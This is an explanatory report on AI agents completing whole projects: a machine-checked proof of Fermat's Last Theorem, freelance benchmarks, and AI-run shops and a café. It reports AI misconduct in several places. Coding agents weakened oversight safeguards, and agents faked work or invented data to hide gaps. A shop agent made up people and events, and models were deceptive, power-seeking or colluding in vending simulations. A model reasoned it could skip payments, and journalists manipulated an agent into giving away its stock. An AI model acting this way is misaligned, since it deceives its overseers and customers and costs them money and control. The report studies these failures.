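Formal mathematics avoids much of this uncertainty because a computer can check the result. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995.

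The agents had to formalise a known proof, which means rewriting it in a language called Lean so that software can check every logical step. The Lean version must fill in the steps that a proof written for people leaves to the reader. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years. The finished version has about 13 million lines of code and 29,511 theorems.

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds formalisation tools, directed the agents. Anthropic describes his mathematical input as occasional high-level instructions, such as telling them to soon finish Mazur's theorem, one of the main ingredients. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people otherwise offered some encouragement but wrote no mathematics or Lean code beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

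Peng probably contributed most before the successful run, by building a platform that let the agents coordinate and recover from confusion, rather than by correcting individual steps. In earlier attempts, the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, which Peng's group had designed. Prove2Me keeps a shared map of theorem statements and how they depend on each other, so an agent can see what is missing and choose what to prove next. It also stores a plain-language description of each statement, which helps agents find and reuse earlier work. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory where Peng works, explains that people and agents can tackle these "missions" in parallel.

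Within that scaffold, the agents did much of what a project manager would do. They wrote the intermediate statements, and other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, an agent reviewed an estimate that one result would take "days" and found that the result depended on a theorem estimated to take months. The agents' forecasts were not always accurate. On the morning of the fifth day, they had allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but they finished the argument that evening.

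Lean checked the logic and two independent programs checked the result, so nobody had to read the 13 million lines to establish that the proof was correct. One of the programs also confirmed that the agents had proved the theorem as stated in Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics. This matters because Lean would accept a valid proof of a subtly different theorem. The independent checks are also useful because Lean itself can have bugs. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes one that made some versions of Lean accept a bogus proof of the same theorem.

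The project shows how long agents can work with little steering when the goal is exact and the checker is reliable. It was not autonomous action in the sense used here, because the work had no effect outside the agents' workspace before the checks. The agents also relied heavily on earlier human work. They built on Mathlib, followed a published version of Wiles's argument, and adapted 106 files from two existing projects. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, said the result shows nothing new about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. Most AI research has no checker equivalent to Lean, and often it has no exact goal.

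### Choosing problems

Agents can already choose many of the smaller problems within a larger project. The Fermat agents decided which intermediate theorems to attempt, with only occasional advice about priorities.

Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If "matched" means that Claude made the same choice, the result shows that Claude increasingly imitates researchers, but not that it would make better decisions. If it means that Claude's choice was at least as good, the result is stronger evidence that agents could take over such decisions.

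The ability to choose a whole research direction is harder to test, because years may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good. The public evidence that agents can do this is weak, and the useless test designs that METR got from models are evidence against it. OpenAI's small planning share is consistent with that result, but it only shows what researchers delegated. They might choose problems themselves even if agents were good at it, because they care about the answer or enjoy choosing.

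### Judging results

Agents are most ready to take over judging work that software can check conclusively. Fermat is the clearest example, and some AI research comes close. In METR's pilot on speeding up a program, for instance, anyone could time the result. It is much harder to judge whether an experiment tested the right idea, or whether a small improvement will carry over to a larger model.

AI systems judge a growing amount of work that can't be checked exactly. OpenAI's success rates and Anthropic's automation levels both depend on AI classifiers. Anthropic also uses automated monitoring to decide which agent activity people should see. Each week, the system flags about 100,000 transcripts and passes about 50 of the most urgent to human reviewers. People therefore review about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and rely on the system to pick the right ones.

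This is evidence that companies are willing to delegate judgment, but not that the judgments are good. One risk is that agents may alter the system that checks their work, in which case a clean report from it is weak evidence that the work is sound. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Independent checkers, like those in the Fermat project, reduce this risk, but they are easier to build for a proof than for a research finding.

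### Deciding to stop or release

Automated systems already stop individual actions. Anthropic's real-time monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked roughly one in 47,000. An agent that monitors a training run could similarly be allowed to halt it when something breaks, since a person could restart the run later with limited losses.

Stopping a whole line of research or releasing a model is a different kind of decision because somebody must weigh commercial benefits against risks to people outside the company. OpenAI says that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems", and they did so when the company paused some of its training in the summer of 2026. Agents can gather evidence for such decisions, but there is little public evidence about how well they would make them. A release may be impossible to undo once others have copied or misused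 the model. By the earlier cost argument, human checks should last longest for these decisions, even if agents become better than people at predicting most of the consequences.

Companies can set some conditions for these decisions in advance. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. Overall progress must be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and there must be a plausible case that AI automation caused the increase. Anthropic has said that it may meet the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 spans that twofold rate, so the measurements alone cannot settle the question, and someone still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept before acting.

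## Freelance projects done by AI from start to finish

Freelance work is a cleaner test of whether AI can do a whole job than research inside an AI company. A client describes what they want, a professional delivers it, and anyone can then compare an AI's attempt with the professional's work. The Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI, makes this comparison for 240 projects. Its main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best published rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November, though the conditions changed over that period.

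### What the index contains

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past work from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and added a few dozen projects from elsewhere. The collection covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including animation, architecture, product design, audio, games and data analysis. It represents more than 6,000 hours of work worth $143,991. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the largest took hundreds of hours and cost thousands of dollars.

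Each project consists of a written brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. An AI agent receives the brief and files and has to produce its own finished work. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. They don't penalise the AI for small flaws that the professional's version also has. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

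The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time in 2025, but almost every submission failed, and two people who each passed a random 2.5% of the submissions would agree about 95% of the time. Later checks by Mazeika and colleagues provide better evidence of the evaluators' reliability. They re-examined every success, and in a random sample of 50 comparisons they found no acceptable work that evaluators had rejected. They expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves, because close calls should become more common.

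The automation rate is the share of projects in the index that AI can complete, and those projects don't represent all freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues left out most writing categories because AI could already complete many of those projects, which makes the index harder than the market as a whole. They also left out work that requires talking with a client or working in a team, which probably makes it easier. The rate counts each project equally, whatever its value. In 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects accounted for only 1.2% of the total value.

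### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | Anthropic |
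| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

Progress was slow at first. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists 3.75% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.17% for Opus 4.6, which completed only four more projects than Manus had. Scores jumped in July, with newer models and a much more generous setup.

In 2025, agents could spend up to $30 on a project, and those that operated a desktop had an hour by default. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had up to 24 hours and a full Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs. These included Blender for 3D modelling, GIMP for images, Kdenlive for video and Audacity for sound. Projects that needed heavy computing, such as rendering or simulation, also got a powerful graphics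 processor. The models ran in their developers' coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with an added tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing.

The spending limit rose to $50 per project, and to $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. But the old limit had not limited what agents did. The average attempt in 2025 cost $2.34 and none reached $30, because the agents declared themselves finished. A bigger budget helps only if something makes the agent keep working. In July, a second agent acted as a critic and sent back unsatisfactory work.

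The rise to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and a better setup, and separating the two would require running an old model in the new setup. The July results are easier to compare with each other. Of the 240 projects, Fable 5 completed about 38, Opus 4.8 completed 20 and GPT-5.5 completed 15. The gap of five between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be luck, but the gap of 18 between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 probably isn't. An interruption in testing made little difference to Fable 5's score. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026) reported an earlier figure of 16.1%, based on the 218 projects it had attempted before American export controls halted the test. Counting all 22 missing projects as failures would still have given 14.6%.

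Anthropic published the November figure, which is for Fable 5.2 at high effort, when it released the model. Comparing the July and November figures directly assumes that the budget, the scaffold and the standard of judging stayed the same. The setup changed between 2025 and July, so that assumption may not hold. Even so, 41.3% is almost double the score of either rival in Anthropic's own table, and differences in setup would have to be very large to explain the whole rise since July.

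In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the gain as proof that the model can handle work that was previously impossible. He also notes that the cheaper Opus 5.5 still does slightly better on two other tests of finished work, and suggests this is because a judge scores them. The Remote Labor Index depends on judges too, so that can't be the full explanation. The kinds of work tested may matter more. A model that is good at animation and 3D modelling could gain a lot on this index and very little on a test made up mostly of office documents.

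Even at a high automation rate, some attempts cost more than they save. By the earlier cost formula, a supervised attempt saves money only if the attempt and the check together cost less than the success rate multiplied by the professional's price. On a $200 project, that limit was about $32 at Fable 5's 15.8% success rate, far below the model's $150 budget. At 41.3%, the limit is about $83. On a project at the average price of $633, the two limits are about $100 and $261, assuming success is equally likely on expensive projects.

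### Redesigning a bathroom

One of the architecture projects shows how much a single brief can demand. The client supplies a scanned official floor plan of an apartment, photographs of the site and a sheet of extra measurements. They want:

- an accurate, to-scale digital tracing of the floor plan;
- three designs for the bathroom, with the toilet in a marked position, and at least three realistic images of each;
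- the 3D models from which those images come;
- six furniture layouts, with detailed lighting, electrical, plumbing and flooring plans for the chosen one.

Small details make the task harder. The original plan is in metric units, but the client wants the furniture layouts in feet and inches. The measurements sheet also shows a door from the living room to the veranda. A person would notice these details while moving between the documents, and an agent that misses one can get several drawings wrong.

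GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model, which was crude, misshapen and had no surface materials. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted it, but a builder who opened the model would not have found the room shown in the picture. An image generator also doesn't necessarily keep the basin or the window in the same place from one view to the next.

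Fable 5 produced a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed model than the other two AIs, but the Center for AI Safety still judged that a client would not accept the work.

The fault is easier to see in a smaller project. A client wanted a 3D model of their engagement ring with a marquise stone, which is long and pointed at both ends, in place of its rectangular emerald-cut one. They also wanted realistic images of the new design in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts by AI. But a jeweller would look at the prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, and these had a simple rounded shape that no professional would have delivered.

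Failures in 2025 were often much cruder. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of submissions, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and some submissions had several of these problems. One agent delivered eight seconds of video to a client who had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly sound effects, audio mixing, simple advertisements, reports and interactive charts. An agent can do most of that work by writing text or code, or with a single call to an image or audio tool, and it rarely has to inspect the result closely.

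### The critic that sends work back

The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work and rarely examined it critically, so it added a separate critic agent to the July setup. The critic opens the finished files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief as a demanding client would. The worker agent then revises until the critic approves the work or the money runs out.

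The Center for AI Safety says the loop improves results but doesn't say by how much. If it does help, the agents must be able to find some faults in review that they miss while working. One plausible reason is that the worker's context is full of its own plans and explanations, so it reads its result as what it planned to produce, much as people do when they proofread their own writing. A critic that starts from the brief and the files doesn't share those assumptions.

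But the critic's judgment still falls far short of a client's. An attempt ends when either the critic approves the work or the budget runs out, and the Center for AI Safety set the budgets so that relatively few projects would reach the limit. Fable 5 still failed about 84% of the projects, so the critic must have approved many of the failures before people rejected them. An agent can improve on its first draft by checking its own work, or having another agent check it, and still be wrong about whether the work is finished.

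### Why an automated judge failed

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge. Like the critic, it opened both versions in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, which matched the human evaluators' pass rate. They then used it on two models that they had not used to adjust it.

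| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

The judge was still useful for ranking the models, since its order closely matched the human one (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). It would be much less useful to a client deciding whether to pay. Even if the judge passed everything that people accepted, at most 44% of the Opus 4.8 work it passed was acceptable, and at most 35% of the GPT-5.5 work.

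The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging the work requires the same skills as doing it. To discover that GPT-5.5 had faked its bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D project in the right program, turn the model around and notice that the geometry doesn't match. Agents are weakest at this kind of work in graphical software. Earlier models tended to fail in obvious ways, such as producing an empty file or a childlike drawing, so a judge that could barely operate the software was good enough. Newer models make mistakes that are harder to see.

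The critic loop may have added to the problem. Workers in the July setup revised their files until an AI critic found no more faults, which would tend to remove the faults an AI can detect and leave the rest. An AI judge with similar blind spots would then find little wrong with the files. The Center for AI Safety's results don't separate this effect from the general difficulty of judging better work.

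Automated grading works better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. The automated grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other, though OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for them. GDPval concentrates on writing, web research and administrative work, where a grader can read most of what it needs without operating specialist software.

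### Longer projects were not harder

METR's time horizons depend on AI failing more often at tasks that take people longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long the professional had worked on them, AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

If a model succeeds at 16% of two-hour projects and 16% of 50-hour projects, it has no sensible time horizon, because its success rate doesn't cross 50% at any length. A curve fitted to the results would put the crossing far outside the data, where it would be meaningless.

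The most likely reason is that the index mixes very different kinds of work. Transcribing music or testing a fast video game may be quick for a skilled person, but current models can't do either reliably. Digital art or code that takes a person hours may take a model minutes. Suppose half the projects in a benchmark are three-hour music transcriptions, which an AI always fails, and the other half are ten-hour interactive charts, which it completes half the time. Success then rises with project length across the benchmark, even if longer charts are harder than shorter ones.

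So this finding is consistent with METR's results for software, where a task's length is a better guide to its difficulty. But a 16-hour horizon for software is not a sound basis for predicting which two-day design jobs an AI can take over.

The data could also hide a modest decline in success as projects get longer, though probably not one as strong as METR finds for code. Freelancers reported the times themselves, often rounding them, and 16% of the projects have no reported time. Random errors in the times would make a real decline look smaller. The best model in July also had only 38 successes, so a gentle decline would be hard to detect.

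### Supervised delivery

The index gives an agent no credit for work that is nearly good enough. Such work may be very useful in ordinary freelancing, because the client can ask for a correction or a professional can finish the job.

*UpBench*, Upwork's benchmark, tests AI agents on real jobs from its marketplace. Expert freelancers divide each job into acceptance criteria, grade the agent's work against each one and explain what is wrong. The agent can then use their comments to try again. Agents completed more jobs with this feedback than without it.

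Some of that improvement comes from the expert's information as well as skill. An expert who wrote the acceptance criteria can tell the agent exactly which one it missed, while an ordinary client may only sense that something is wrong. Some of the improvement may also come from having a second attempt, so the fairest comparison would be with an agent that revises its work using feedback from an AI critic, as in the July tests.

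Completion rates on the two benchmarks are not comparable either, because UpBench's jobs are simpler and are graded against separate criteria, a method that Mazeika and colleagues found too lenient for design work.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared how people and agents did the same tasks in several occupations, and its findings give a reason for dividing the work instead of only reviewing it. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even visual design, which people do by hand in graphical software. They worked 88% faster and cost over 90% less, but their work was of lower quality, and they sometimes concealed gaps in it by inventing data or misusing tools. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture is a later example of the same behaviour.

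The researchers recommend giving agents the steps that are easy to program and leaving the rest to people. This fits the earlier results for pairs that divided the work, and it leaves people with less to check. A designer who builds the 3D model and lets an agent write the schedule of materials doesn't have to check whether an attractive image has an actual model of the room behind it.

### What a self-contained project leaves out

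The professional who did each project also supplied its brief and files, and Mazeika and colleagues checked that an agent would need nothing else. This is necessary for a fair test, but it means that somebody had already done part of the job. Clients often don't know what they want until they see a draft. The index leaves out the work a freelancer does in asking whether the bathroom must fit a wheelchair, or in learning after the second version that the client hates grey tiles.

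The 2025 instructions told agents not to ask questions. Many real projects would go badly under that rule, because an agent that lacks information has to guess, and fixing a polished result built on a wrong guess may take more work than answering a question would have. The index can't show whether agents would recognise when to ask. Emami and colleagues' research agent hardly ever asked, which suggests that agents often don't.

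The index also excludes tutoring, customer service, project management, tests of a client's live website, and work whose results appear only later, such as improving a site's position in search results. In those jobs, the agent's actions affect other people or systems before the work is complete. On the index, an agent's files go only to evaluators, so a company that let an agent send files straight to paying customers would be going beyond what the index tests. The automated judge's record suggests that the company should not rely on AI alone to decide which files are fit to send.

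Tests inside a workplace include some of the work that freelance briefs remove, such as gathering context. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch AI's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and left them to gather the context themselves. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of a task's requirements on average, but a report that meets two-thirds of its requirements still needs revision. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 was one of them, despite scoring 41.3% on the freelance projects.

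The work that clients buy is changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that freelance projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours, and that clients were combining tasks in new ways. Those projects may be bigger because they need rarer skills, so the finding doesn't prove that AI is creating more work for freelancers. But the index uses the same 240 projects every year, most of them from before agents were useful. An agent could eventually complete all of them while clients pay people for larger jobs that the index doesn't include.

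## AI agents running a small shop

A freelance project ends when the agent delivers its files, but a shop keeps going. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark of simulated vending businesses, points out that a seller's decisions affect inventory and cash long afterward. A bad decision one week leaves less money and worse stock for the next. The agent also has to deal with customers, some of whom will try to talk it out of its money.

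The best-documented trials come from Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run. Its agents have sold snacks in offices and managed a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The office agents became much better at trading, but neither the gift shop nor the café had reported a profit by autumn 2026.

### Project Vend's first trial

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers' messages on Slack. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

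The scaffold gave Claudius web search, email, control of checkout prices and a place to keep notes. Claudius needed notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and answered questions for free. The shop sold real goods to real customers, but the staff also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

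The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. Claudius lost money partly by making a habit of selling below cost. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes would cost. Buying a large batch of them caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

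Claudius gave in to customers as well. It handed out discount codes, let people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off. At that discount, an item bought for $2.00 and priced at $2.50 would sell for $1.88. When an employee pointed out that Anthropic employees made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

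The third kind of error was making things up. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. On 31 March, it described a conversation with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked, and then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address. The next morning, it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The episode ended after Claudius wrote notes about a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. In the notes, it claimed that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

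### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December follow-up, describes a more successful business. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, reminders, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also send payment links to collect money before ordering.

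Anthropic also required Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before replying to a request for it. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Two more agents joined the business. Clothius made custom merchandise, often at a profit, and Seymour Cash acted as chief executive and set sales targets for Claudius.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Routine trade had become fairly reliable. Unusual requests still caused trouble:

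- An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree until another employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans trading in onion futures.
- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who reported it as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to employ anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum.
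- During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted the same way. Claudius ended up announcing that a staff member named Mihir was the company's actual chief executive, and the experiment's overseers had to take back control.

Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* journalists test the agent in their newsroom. They quickly manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

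### Vending-Bench, the simulated version

Andon Labs had started with a simulation. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by company co-founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, tests whether an agent can keep making sensible decisions over a long period. Each step, such as ordering drinks or changing a price, is easy, so a failure late in the run is probably due more to the agent losing track than to the difficulty of the work.

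The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate one vending machine. In the current version, a run lasts one simulated year, and the score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this version added dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds.

Early models often began well and then started to fail. An agent might treat an undelivered order as delivered, then repeat itself or give up. Claude once tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. According to The Decoder, such failures happened regardless of the size of the context window, so the agents were not simply running out of space to remember things.

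Scores have since risen a good deal. The record on Andon Labs' leaderboard rose from about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025 to about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, but in a version of the test where several agents run competing machines. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the single-machine version, nearly eight times the February record, though it calculated that figure without having a person play through a simulated year.

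An agent can earn a higher balance by behaving badly as well as by managing the shop better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were deceptive and sought power in the simulation. Opus 4.8 behaved better, but Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8. In the August competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. A human shopkeeper who agreed on a minimum price with competitors could face prosecution.

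Newer models did not always score higher. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned less. A post collected by Backlist, which cites the model's system card, gives weakness against adversarial agents as one reason. At least part of the shortfall therefore came from others being able to exploit the model, rather than from its honesty.

### What the simulation missed

AI agents forget orders and form false beliefs about deliveries even in simulations with no real customers. The failures that depended on real people were mostly social. Real customers started a craze for tungsten cubes, invented a block of votes, and offered an illegal onion contract for fun, none of which simulated customers did in the original benchmark. Anthropic's employees also learned from each other which tricks worked, so the pressure on Claudius changed as it adapted.

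Designers can add a failure to a simulation once they have seen it, as they did with dishonest suppliers and refund demands. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes turning the operating histories of real businesses into repeatable tests, though these will still omit tricks that designers have not yet seen.

Simulations can also produce misconduct that might not occur in a real shop. A slide from the same talk, reproduced by AI Engineer (2026), shows Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Such a model may treat real customers better, so the simulation could make it look worse than it is. But a model could also mistake a real shop for a simulation, and then real people would lose money.

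### A gift shop and a café

Andon Market opened on Union Street in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna the goal of making a profit, along with $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna oversees the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

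Soon after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders called this unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By mid-September, $60,000 of the money was left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found that revenue was far below the cost of the tokens Luna used. The reporter was the only customer on a sunny weekday afternoon. To buy a soft drink, the reporter had to pick up a telephone and order it from Luna, even though a clerk was standing at the counter. Luna misheard the brand name "Olipop" as "lollipop".

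The shop spent an average of about $8,000 a month more than it took in. At that rate, its remaining money would run out in spring 2027, but the average probably overstates the continuing losses, because opening a shop involves one-off costs. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and without a similar shop run by a human manager for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the loss is due to Luna. The choice of stock probably added to the loss. The reporter compared the stock to joke Christmas presents, and Shop! Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* mentions a surplus of toilet seat covers and a lack of window displays.

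The Stockholm café has similar problems. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and opened the café in mid-April with a budget of just over $21,000. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink but had less than $5,000 of the budget left, largely because of setup costs. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that most days brought fewer than ten purchases. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in, not counting wages or coffee beans.

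People do all the physical work in both businesses. Luna began with two full-time employees, who greet customers and restock shelves. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so that their livelihoods don't depend on Luna's judgment alone. In Stockholm, baristas make the coffee, and Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) mentions a woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby and occasionally comes in to deal with the till and technical problems.

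Accounts differ on how many decisions people make. In a Fortune article (2026), Petersson describes the shop as having zero human "decision-makers". *On Running a Real Business*, a text attributed to Luna itself, states that nobody approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards or its changes to staff schedules in advance. According to the text, Luna takes broken tools and strategic doubts to its human overseers, whom it calls "the Board". Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases, while the SFGate reporter wrote that people had to rubber-stamp every decision. Luna most likely makes small decisions alone and needs approval for expensive ones. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, since the agent can lose track of what it has done.

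### Better models, better tools or stricter procedure

Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so the office shop can't show exactly how much each contributed. The simulation helps separate their effects because every model runs the same business in it.

AI agents seem to have become better at pursuing a goal over weeks mainly because the models improved. Scores on Vending-Bench rose without a human manager or new shop software that could explain the gain. Adding an AI manager, Seymour Cash, to the office shop helped much less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of those gave up all the revenue from a sale. Seymour Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Some nights, it and the agent running the shop exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence"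 for hours. Both ran on the same model, so the manager shared the weaknesses it was supposed to correct.

Better tools helped most obviously with memory. Once the inventory list always displayed the purchase price, Claudius no longer had to remember to look for it. Ordinary notes help only if the agent remembers to check them. Luna wrote an attendance policy for Andon Market and then forgot it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months it gave warnings and arranged training, but it took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

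Resistance to persuasion improved least. Better prompts reduced unwise discounts, but Anthropic's employees had also grown tired of asking for them, and the journalists' success shows that the results depended heavily on who the customers were. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them act more like a friend who wants to be nice than like a business. A firm limit in the software, such as a checkout that blocks prices below cost, may work better than a smarter model or a stricter prompt, because it holds even when a customer persuades the agent.

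Procedure helped most in avoiding mistakes, since the compulsory research caught bad prices before Claudius quoted them. It helped less in noticing mistakes already made. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Andon Labs post reporting that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff warned that they would probably explode. To stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for sandwiches. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. In each case, the person on the spot could see the problem at once.

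There is little evidence that agents have become better at knowing when to ask. In the second phase, Claudius checked with a person before every purchase, but only because Anthropic had given it no way to pay. Luna immediately reported a broken checkout tool, but a fault like that is easy to recognise, whereas nothing about the onion contract suggested a need to ask a lawyer. It is harder to recognise that something might be missing, and a permission rule can make up for failing to do so only where somebody has foreseen the problem.

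### Is a shop with human help still centaur work?

A sceptic could say that these businesses are still centaurs, or human-AI teams, whose human members are out of sight. People sign the leases, approve large purchases, step in when the agents make bad decisions and stack the shelves. One of Luna's clerks told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store himself and an AI had a checklist.

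The objection is right about some of this help. When a person must approve a purchase or a dismissal before it happens, the agent is only proposing it. The rescue from the false chief executive was also clearly an intervention. But when a person stacks shelves with what the agent has chosen, the agent is still running the shop, just as a human manager can run one without touching the stock.

Many of the agents' actions also took effect before anyone reviewed them. Claudius gave discounts that cost real money, and Luna sent instructions to employees and ordered greeting cards. A shop can therefore be autonomous in pricing but supervised in purchasing, and a single label for the whole business would miss that difference.

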